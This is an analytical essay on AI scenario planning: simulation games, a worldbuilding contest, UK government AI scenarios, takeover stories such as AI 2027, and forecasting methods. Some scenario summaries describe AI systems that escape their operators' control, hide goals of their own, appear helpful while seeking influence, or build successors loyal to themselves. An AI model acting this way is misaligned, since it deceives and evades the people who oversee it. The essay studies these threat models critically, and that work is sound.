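Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, review 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. By then, each team also had a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and could take only two policy actions per turn. Transformative AI was at the top of the technology tree. Every team that deployed it rolled for safety, and a single unsafe system meant a bad ending for everyone.

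The facilitators identified twelve groups of recurring patterns. Companies lobbied governments about safety while neglecting it themselves. Spying was widespread. Several teams often reached transformative AI in the same final turn, and in quite a few games the runner-up attacked to stop the leader. Governments reacted late, and global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually cheated. Facilitators offered the deploying team a chance to delay for safety in almost every game, and no team took it.

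Several of these patterns follow from the rules. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues designed the game so that companies would outpace any government that failed to plan ahead. All the teams were American or Chinese, so any blocs were almost bound to form along those lines. An American president who tried to nationalise a company faced extra checks, such as opposition in Congress, so the rules largely produced the finding that nationalisation is easier in China. The safety rolls also make an unsafe deployment more likely when several teams deploy systems. If three teams each deploy a system with an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent.

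The players' backgrounds explain other patterns. Most players were young, educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Players tended to portray China as steady and careful about safety, and to treat a change from a Democratic to a Republican president as disruptive. Many were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and even Americans struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties. These portrayals are better evidence of what Western AI specialists think of the two governments than of how those governments would behave.

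The players' refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss, because they were free to wait and many already worried about AI safety. But the game rewarded them for winning, and a bad roll had no consequences outside the game.

Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the roles. Researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, but they can't yet do this for a game about the 2030s. The game's designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly to keep the politics familiar, and by 2024 they found the faster pace surprisingly accurate.

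Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players came to accept that transformative AI was possible and learned some humility about strategy. These are the impressions of three facilitators who also designed the game and co-wrote the study. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Their impressions don't show that any player later made a different decision at work.

The facilitators changed their minds too, becoming more worried about war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if a treaty protected the autonomy of Western states. In the American port workshop described earlier, experts came to favour whatever suited the one scenario they had read. Some of the facilitators' change of mind may have the same cause, since they had watched variations on one story for nearly four years.

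### A contest for hopeful worlds

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, offered prizes of up to $100,000 for hopeful and plausible worlds set in 2045. The rules of its *Worldbuilding competition* required entrants to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years, that the United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and that there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes.

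Each team submitted a timeline with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year from 2022. Teams also wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life, answered a set of questions, and made a piece of art, music or video. The contest attracted 144 teams with 352 members from 44 countries, and the Institute chose 20 finalists.

Core Central was one of the two worlds that shared second place. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) says that a joint team from two Cambridge research centres created Core Central. The team included Lara Mani, who had also helped to develop Intelligence Rising. The Future of Life Institute explains in its podcast about the winners that a single central AGI system governs this world, which eventually moves beyond nation states.

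Requiring a good outcome makes people describe what they want instead of only listing dangers. It also brings out disagreements, since many people would dread being governed by a single AGI system. The yearly timeline is useful too, because it requires teams to explain, year by year, how today's politics could lead to a happy 2045.

But the requirement hides how unlikely the good outcome may be. One entrant told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it did in their story and for people to handle it well enough to survive. Shell's planners had used an artificially good future to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. Readers could use the contest entries in the same way by counting the lucky events in each timeline. However, the rules built two of the luckiest events, peace and a stable balance of power, into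 every team's timeline.

The Institute hoped the worlds would inspire real initiatives. It describes a podcast series and other media work as follow-up, but these do not show that anyone changed a plan.

### The first British scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, wrote its first AI scenarios quickly, for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the office did this with help from more than 70 experts.

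The Office listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations, then struck out implausible pairs of outcomes. Ruling out one pair, say open access with close global cooperation, removes eight combinations, so the Office would have had to reject at least three pairs to reach its shortlist of 13. Experts then voted, and the Office chose the five futures that seemed most varied and informative.

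The Office left new British policies out of all its stories so that officials could use them to test their own. It also excluded any largely benign future, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. The Future of Life Institute's contest had ruled out bad endings. Since both organisers restricted the possible endings, the mood of the stories is not evidence of whether AI will turn out well.

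Reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and building international cooperation looked helpful across the scenarios. These options are robust, but so broad that few officials would oppose them. The harder choices were whether to allow open access to powerful models, how fast development should go, and who should benefit. The Government Office for Science listed these as trade-offs for policymakers to settle.

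### The 2026 update

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, replaces all five stories. By then, AI systems had begun to carry out long tasks on their own. In March 2024, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, with a 50 percent success rate. By February 2026, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same rate. Investment in AI and its use had also grown, the Chinese company DeepSeek had challenged America's lead, and the US government had shifted its focus from safety towards growth.

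The Office kept the five uncertainties, renamed most of them and added a sixth by separating labour displacement from adoption. A hospital can use AI in every department without dismissing anyone, so one score could not describe both. Each future now has six scores from 1 to 5. A high distribution score means many companies and countries compete and access is wide, and a high security score means AI is safer.

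| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the full stories. The Office's separate list of changes gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution.

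In **Slow Burn**, progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. Progress is just as slow in **Open Frontier**, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best closed ones. This helps both small businesses and criminals, and some AI systems escape their operators' control.

In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people still supervise it. Wages rise, and allies agree on safety standards. In the **Transformation Economy**, AI is just as capable, but companies use it to replace staff. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Two American companies dominate the market, and much of the profit goes abroad.

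In **Take-Off**, AI research becomes automated and AI surpasses experts at nearly every mental task. The leading system has acquired hidden goals, and its developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China.

Four of the new futures are loosely based on earlier ones. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn. "AI 'Wild West'" became Open Frontier, and the Office cut its capability score from 3 to 1. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and the Office raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because mass job losses require most firms to use AI. The Office also merged the two most advanced earlier futures into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with opportunities.

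The first four futures now form two pairs with equal capability, which is an improvement. An official can compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy and see how much depends on what employers and governments do with the same technology. Take-Off has no such counterpart. In the 2023 set, one of the two most capable futures scored 1 for safety and the other scored 4. The merger removed that contrast, so an official can no longer use the scenarios to explore what very capable AI would mean for Britain if it stayed under control.

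Some assumptions in the stories also affect the results. In Transformation Economy, job losses reduce spending and cancel nearly all the expected growth. Unemployment is at least as bad in Take-Off, yet the economy booms because the wealthy spend and invest. A tax on AI profits could therefore look pointless in the first scenario and lucrative in the second. The scenarios differ in who earns the profits and what they do with them, but neither factor is among the six uncertainties.

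The Augmented Growth scenario also comes close to breaking the rule against including British policy, because its safety standards come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. An official testing a plan for international standards against this scenario would find such standards already in place.

### Slow Burn and the AI of 2026

Slow Burn has the slowest AI progress of the scenarios in the 2026 set. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and beats experts in software and cybersecurity, but it struggles with new ideas and open-ended work. Progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short and current designs reach their limits. A market correction in 2028 closes many start-ups, and developers concentrate on selling products. Legal liability, unreliability and public opposition keep companies from giving AI much freedom,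 so job losses fall mainly on junior staff and the economy gains little.

The timing doesn't fit well with the Government Office for Science's own evidence. The Office says that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, though the rise from four minutes to 12 hours was faster, with a doubling roughly every three months. Even at the slower rate, the length would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 350 hours, or two months of full-time work, by the end of 2028. Yet AI in the slow futures completes software tasks that take a person only days. Reliability may explain part of the gap, since the 12-hour figure is for tasks on which a model can fail half the time. For the rest, progress would have to slow well before 2028.

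Slow Burn also assumes that AI will still be poor at producing novel insights in 2030. The Office's evidence review, published with the scenarios in June 2026, found that general-purpose systems struggled with original ideas but already showed signs of progress, so AI could overcome this limit well before 2030.

Adoption in 2026 looks more like Slow Burn. About a quarter of British firms use AI, according to the Government Office for Science, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms do. Use is far more common in large businesses and in sectors such as finance and communications. In Slow Burn, use is similarly concentrated in well-resourced digital companies.

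Transformation Economy's large shifts in employment begin only in 2029, so it could look much the same as Slow Burn in 2026, and none of this makes Slow Burn likely. Useful signposts would distinguish the two scenarios before then, such as whether AI improves at open-ended research as quickly as it has at mathematics, and whether companies start letting it finish projects without review. The Office asks officials to decide for themselves what to monitor.

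### How the health department used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials like the scenarios, but the business students in the forecasting experiment also liked the scenarios that made their decisions worse.

The Office gives one detailed example, the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its strategies. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how well the health system could deploy it, govern it and keep the benefits in Britain. It chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and refined them through interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others. The Office names no policy that the department changed as a result.

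The department dropped both slow futures, which were the ones most likely to expose overconfidence in AI. For example, a plan to train fewer radiologists might work in all three remaining futures but leave hospitals short of staff if progress slowed.

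## Stories of AI takeover and transition, and the probabilities attached to them, 2019 to 2026

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, often write one long story and try to include every step, whereas an official comparing five futures needs only an outline of each. Some researchers write takeover scenarios, in which AI systems gain decisive power against human wishes. Others write transition scenarios, which describe how society moves from today's AI to far more capable AI, whether that ends well or badly.

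A single story is a poor test of a plan, and its purpose is closer to that of Kahn's war stories. The claim that "AI could take over" is hard to argue with because it is so vague. To turn it into a story, a writer has to explain who builds the system, why its goals differ from theirs, why their tests miss the difference, and why they keep using the system. This detail makes a missing step obvious and lets a sceptic name the step that seems wrong.

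### From mechanisms to dates

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described two ways people could lose control of AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, which may differ from what they want. A police force, for example, could use it to reduce reported crime without preventing crime. As AI runs more of the economy, it gets better at reaching such targets, and people gradually lose the ability to notice or correct the difference. In the second, training happens to favour systems that seek influence, because they earn high scores by appearing helpful. Many of these systems then fail together during a war or some other shock, and people can't regain control.

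Christiano gave no dates and named no companies, so his essay has aged well but is nearly impossible to test. No event by 2026 could have shown that either mechanism was wrong.

Daniel Kokotajlo took the opposite approach in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which described AI's future year by year, starting in 2022. He and his later co-authors list four successful predictions, all made more than a year before ChatGPT: models that write out their reasoning, extra computing power spent on each answer, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date could take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

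Both verdicts come from people who later worked on the sequel, though they admit the story got many things wrong. Kokotajlo expected AI to match human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in an online league in 2022. He was worse at predicting people's response to the technology than the technology itself. He expected propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened on anything like that scale.

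### How AI 2027 works

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 story. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a research group, to write the sequel. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) again wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and wrote another the same way. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-play games like Intelligence Rising, and on comments from more than 100 people.

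In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and trains AI systems to do AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, so milestones that might have been years apart arrive within months of each other in 2027. AI first outperforms the best programmers, then the best AI researchers, and then people in general. China's AI development is close behind. In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

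The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a small group of people controls the most powerful technology in history. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

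Nearly everything in these stories depends on the assumption that automating research makes it much faster. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a rival view in which new ideas get harder to find, or research has to wait for hardware and data. On that view, superintelligence could come a decade or more after research is automated.

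OpenBrain's dominance is a less important assumption. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), varies it by giving OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

### What the date in the title means

Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, 2028 15 percent, 2029 10 percent, 2030 8 percent and every later year less than that has 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he thought there was about an 80 percent chance that events would move more slowly.

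Their way of writing also tends to make events in a story happen too fast. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of taking three months and a 30 percent chance of taking nine. If the author always picks the most likely next event, the story takes 15 months. But the chance of no delays is only 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. The most likely total is 21 months, and the average is 24. An author can correct for this by adding delays that no event in the story explains, but that defeats part of the purpose of writing a story.

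### Grading the predictions

Unlike Christiano's essay, *AI 2027* contains many numbers that anyone can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. They then applied that rate to the story's later dates. The rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after the story was published. At 65 percent of the pace, 21 months becomes 32, which moves the start to late 2027. The same calculation moves the takeoff's end from December 2027 to mid-2029.

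*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), the most recent full grading, puts progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, depending on which measures count and how they are combined. The story's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", held up very well, but its mid-2026 chapter did not. China has apparently not merged its AI projects into one. The authors also doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are as secure as the story's OpenBrain, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents, though their protection against model theft may be better. The worst numerical miss was public attention, which the authors expected to grow much faster than their chosen survey shows, but they now think the survey was a poor measure.

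The authors also chose the measures and graded their own predictions. One measure, how much AI speeds up software research, scored only 17 percent in February. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so the baseline in the story was too high. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, run by an outsider, shows evidence for and against each prediction but uses the authors' grades as one reference point.

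The forecasting company FutureSearch provides a better check, because its forecasters studied the authors' models before publication and expected slower progress. A year later, they found many of the story's predictions "scarily close" to reality. They also noted that the authors had moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025, then back in early 2026.

| Date of forecast | What the authors expected |
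|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with later medians |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo moves AGI to about 2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moves his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All six authors of the update expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

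The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using. A superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, is an AI that the company would rather keep than its whole research staff.

The November update came less than three months after the August one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and his colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is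 five months ahead of the story. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so the lead could be much smaller.

### Objections to AI 2027

Vivid detail encourages the conjunction fallacy, and Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more vivid. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case is valuable even if that case is unlikely. That is a good defence of writing the story but a weaker one of putting a year in the title, and the website had no note about modes and medians until November 2025, seven months after publication.

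Critics also doubt the models behind the dates. The August update shows why, since its forecast for an automated coder shifts by two and a half years depending on one uncertain number, the current speedup from AI. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, an extra speed of 1, and that this extra speed doubled every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup, or an extra speed of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028. An Anthropic staff survey put the current speedup at fourfold, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Kokotajlo's own lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would push it back to spring 2030.

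The AI Futures Project replies that two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of task AI can complete, gave similar dates. This is only mildly reassuring, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have been unconsciously confirming their existing views. In August, even the fastest version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The model was a poor guide to those three months, though they deserve credit for publishing a forecast that could look wrong so soon.

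A third worry is that a published scenario can change the events it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target because every chipmaker knew that falling behind the trend meant falling behind its rivals. A company that reads about a rival automating research in 2027 has a reason to hurry, and American officials who read about a close race with China may decide to race. AI 2027 says that its story "is not a recommendation or exhortation", uses a fictional company to avoid singling anyone out, and announced plans to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best competing scenarios. Its team has since urged a pause followed by an international agreement.

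Influential people read these stories. The 2021 story helped Kokotajlo get a job at OpenAI, and US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Neither case shows that a story sped up or slowed down AI.

### What the gradual stories leave out

Later papers describe mechanisms similar to Christiano's first. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that accumulate until society collapses. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests.

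In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in both stories society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any resistance, and that their feedback loops only make things worse. He lists mechanisms that could counteract the slide or lead to different outcomes: people organise for and against AI, countries adopt it at different speeds, and some users become attached to it while others rebel. He also argues that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any superintelligence exists, just as a sound bank fails if enough customers believe it will.

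Jedlička is right that these mechanisms belong in the stories. Kokotajlo's 2021 story and *AI 2027* support him, since both were least accurate about how people would react. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and it could fail. Workers can strike only while employers need them, and in the gradual stories employers stop needing them, so resistance would have to come early to work. Public attention to AI has so far grown more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, which is a reason to doubt that resistance will come early enough.

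The AI Futures Project has moved further from Jedlička's advice. Since August 2026 it has assumed in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret as statements about technology, but a government that wants to know what will happen has to estimate the effects of politics for itself.

### Turning stories into questions

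Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, proposed asking forecasters about the early signs of a story instead of the probability of the whole story. Asking for the probability of the whole invites the errors that Tetlock found among his experts. In their method, planners write several scenarios, then give forecasters a cluster of short-term questions for each one. The answers to a cluster together indicate whether events are moving toward that scenario, though no single answer settles which future is coming. Scoblic and Tetlock promised policymakers "regular updates" on which future was likely to emerge. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, quotes this promise in its advertising.

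The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock also helped to found, used conditional forecasts to look for good questions about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 worried experts, who gave AI about a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 sceptics, mainly forecasters with excellent records, who gave it 0.12 percent. The two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. For each candidate question, people estimated the risk if the answer was yes and again if it was no, because the question was useful only if the two estimates differed.

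Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus turned these ideas into a full procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026). The government that was considering a licence for AI developers could use it as follows. The probabilities in this example are invented.

1. **Scope.** The government has to decide by early 2028 how many inspectors to hire.
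2. **Break down a scenario.** In one of its four futures, fast progress with concentrated control, AI does nearly all the research at a few companies by the end of 2029. Planners give this a 30 percent chance. One driver is the automation of research, and one signal of that is AI finishing long projects alone. This becomes a question: will an independent evaluator report before 2028 that an AI system completes three-week software projects at least half the time?
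3. **Map the questions.** Planners arrange all their questions by driver and put first those whose answers would change the most.
4. **Feed the forecasts back.** Planners update the scenario as forecasts move, and rewrite it if an answer contradicts one of its assumptions.
5. **Report and repeat.** They brief ministers in time for the budget, then start again.

Suppose planners give the scenario a 30 percent chance, and think a yes is 90 percent likely if the scenario is coming true and 40 percent likely if it isn't. The overall chance of a yes is then (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.55. If the answer is yes, the scenario's probability becomes 0.27 / 0.55, or 49 percent. If it is no, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.45, or 7 percent. The government can act before the answer is known. If forecasters raise the chance of a yes from 55 to 80 percent during 2027, the scenario's probability rises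 to (0.8 × 0.49) + (0.2 × 0.07), or about 41 percent, and ministers might start hiring.

A question about whether some company will announce a record-breaking model in 2027 is less informative. If a yes is 95 percent likely in the scenario and 90 percent likely otherwise, a yes raises the scenario's probability from 30 to only 31 percent. On average, the answer to the first question moves that probability ten times as far.

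The arithmetic resembles cross-impact analysis and has the same weakness, since the conditional probabilities are opinions. Planners can also easily count the same evidence twice. If they add a second test of long projects and treat it as independent, two positive results raise the scenario's probability to 68 percent. But if the two tests always agree, the second adds no information and the probability should remain 49 percent.

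### Do short-term answers say anything about the long term?

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to plan around one date. They recommend asking how the outcome would change if a policy were adopted, and setting triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI completing multiweek software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Like the British health department, they set aside the possibility of slow progress. They largely assume that AI will keep advancing and do not develop a scenario in which it stalls.

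Their own review raises the main objection to this advice, which is that forecasters who do well on questions about next year may do badly on unprecedented events decades away, and nobody has a record of forecasting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that the problem is serious. Its participants expected the answer to one of their best short-term questions to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the two groups. They could learn from near-term answers how capable AI was becoming, but they disagreed mostly about what would happen after that.

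This matters less for the licensing government, which needs to know whether inspectors will be able to keep up in 2029. A test result from 2027 bears directly on that, but it would be much weaker evidence about whether *AI 2027*'s race or slowdown ending was more likely. The advice therefore works best for decisions that depend on events a few years away. Sarma and colleagues go too far, though, when they call the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 one "of limited operational consequence". A government that needs two years to set up an inspectorate would be ready for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027.

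No trial has yet shown that combining scenarios with forecasts improves decisions. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes itself as exploratory. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue that forecasting should supplement the scenario work intelligence analysts already do, but they offer guidance and don't test it. Mellers and colleagues' experiment compared short training modules and scored forecasts, not decisions.

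Better forecasts might not change decisions. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, from fp21, a think tank on American foreign policy, cites a study of two government forecasting efforts in which policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts. One of the efforts was a tournament run for the Director of National Intelligence. Ministers might use forecasts more if the questions were linked to scenarios they already use. To test this, researchers could randomly give some planning teams scenarios alone and others scenarios with live forecasts, then compare their decisions.
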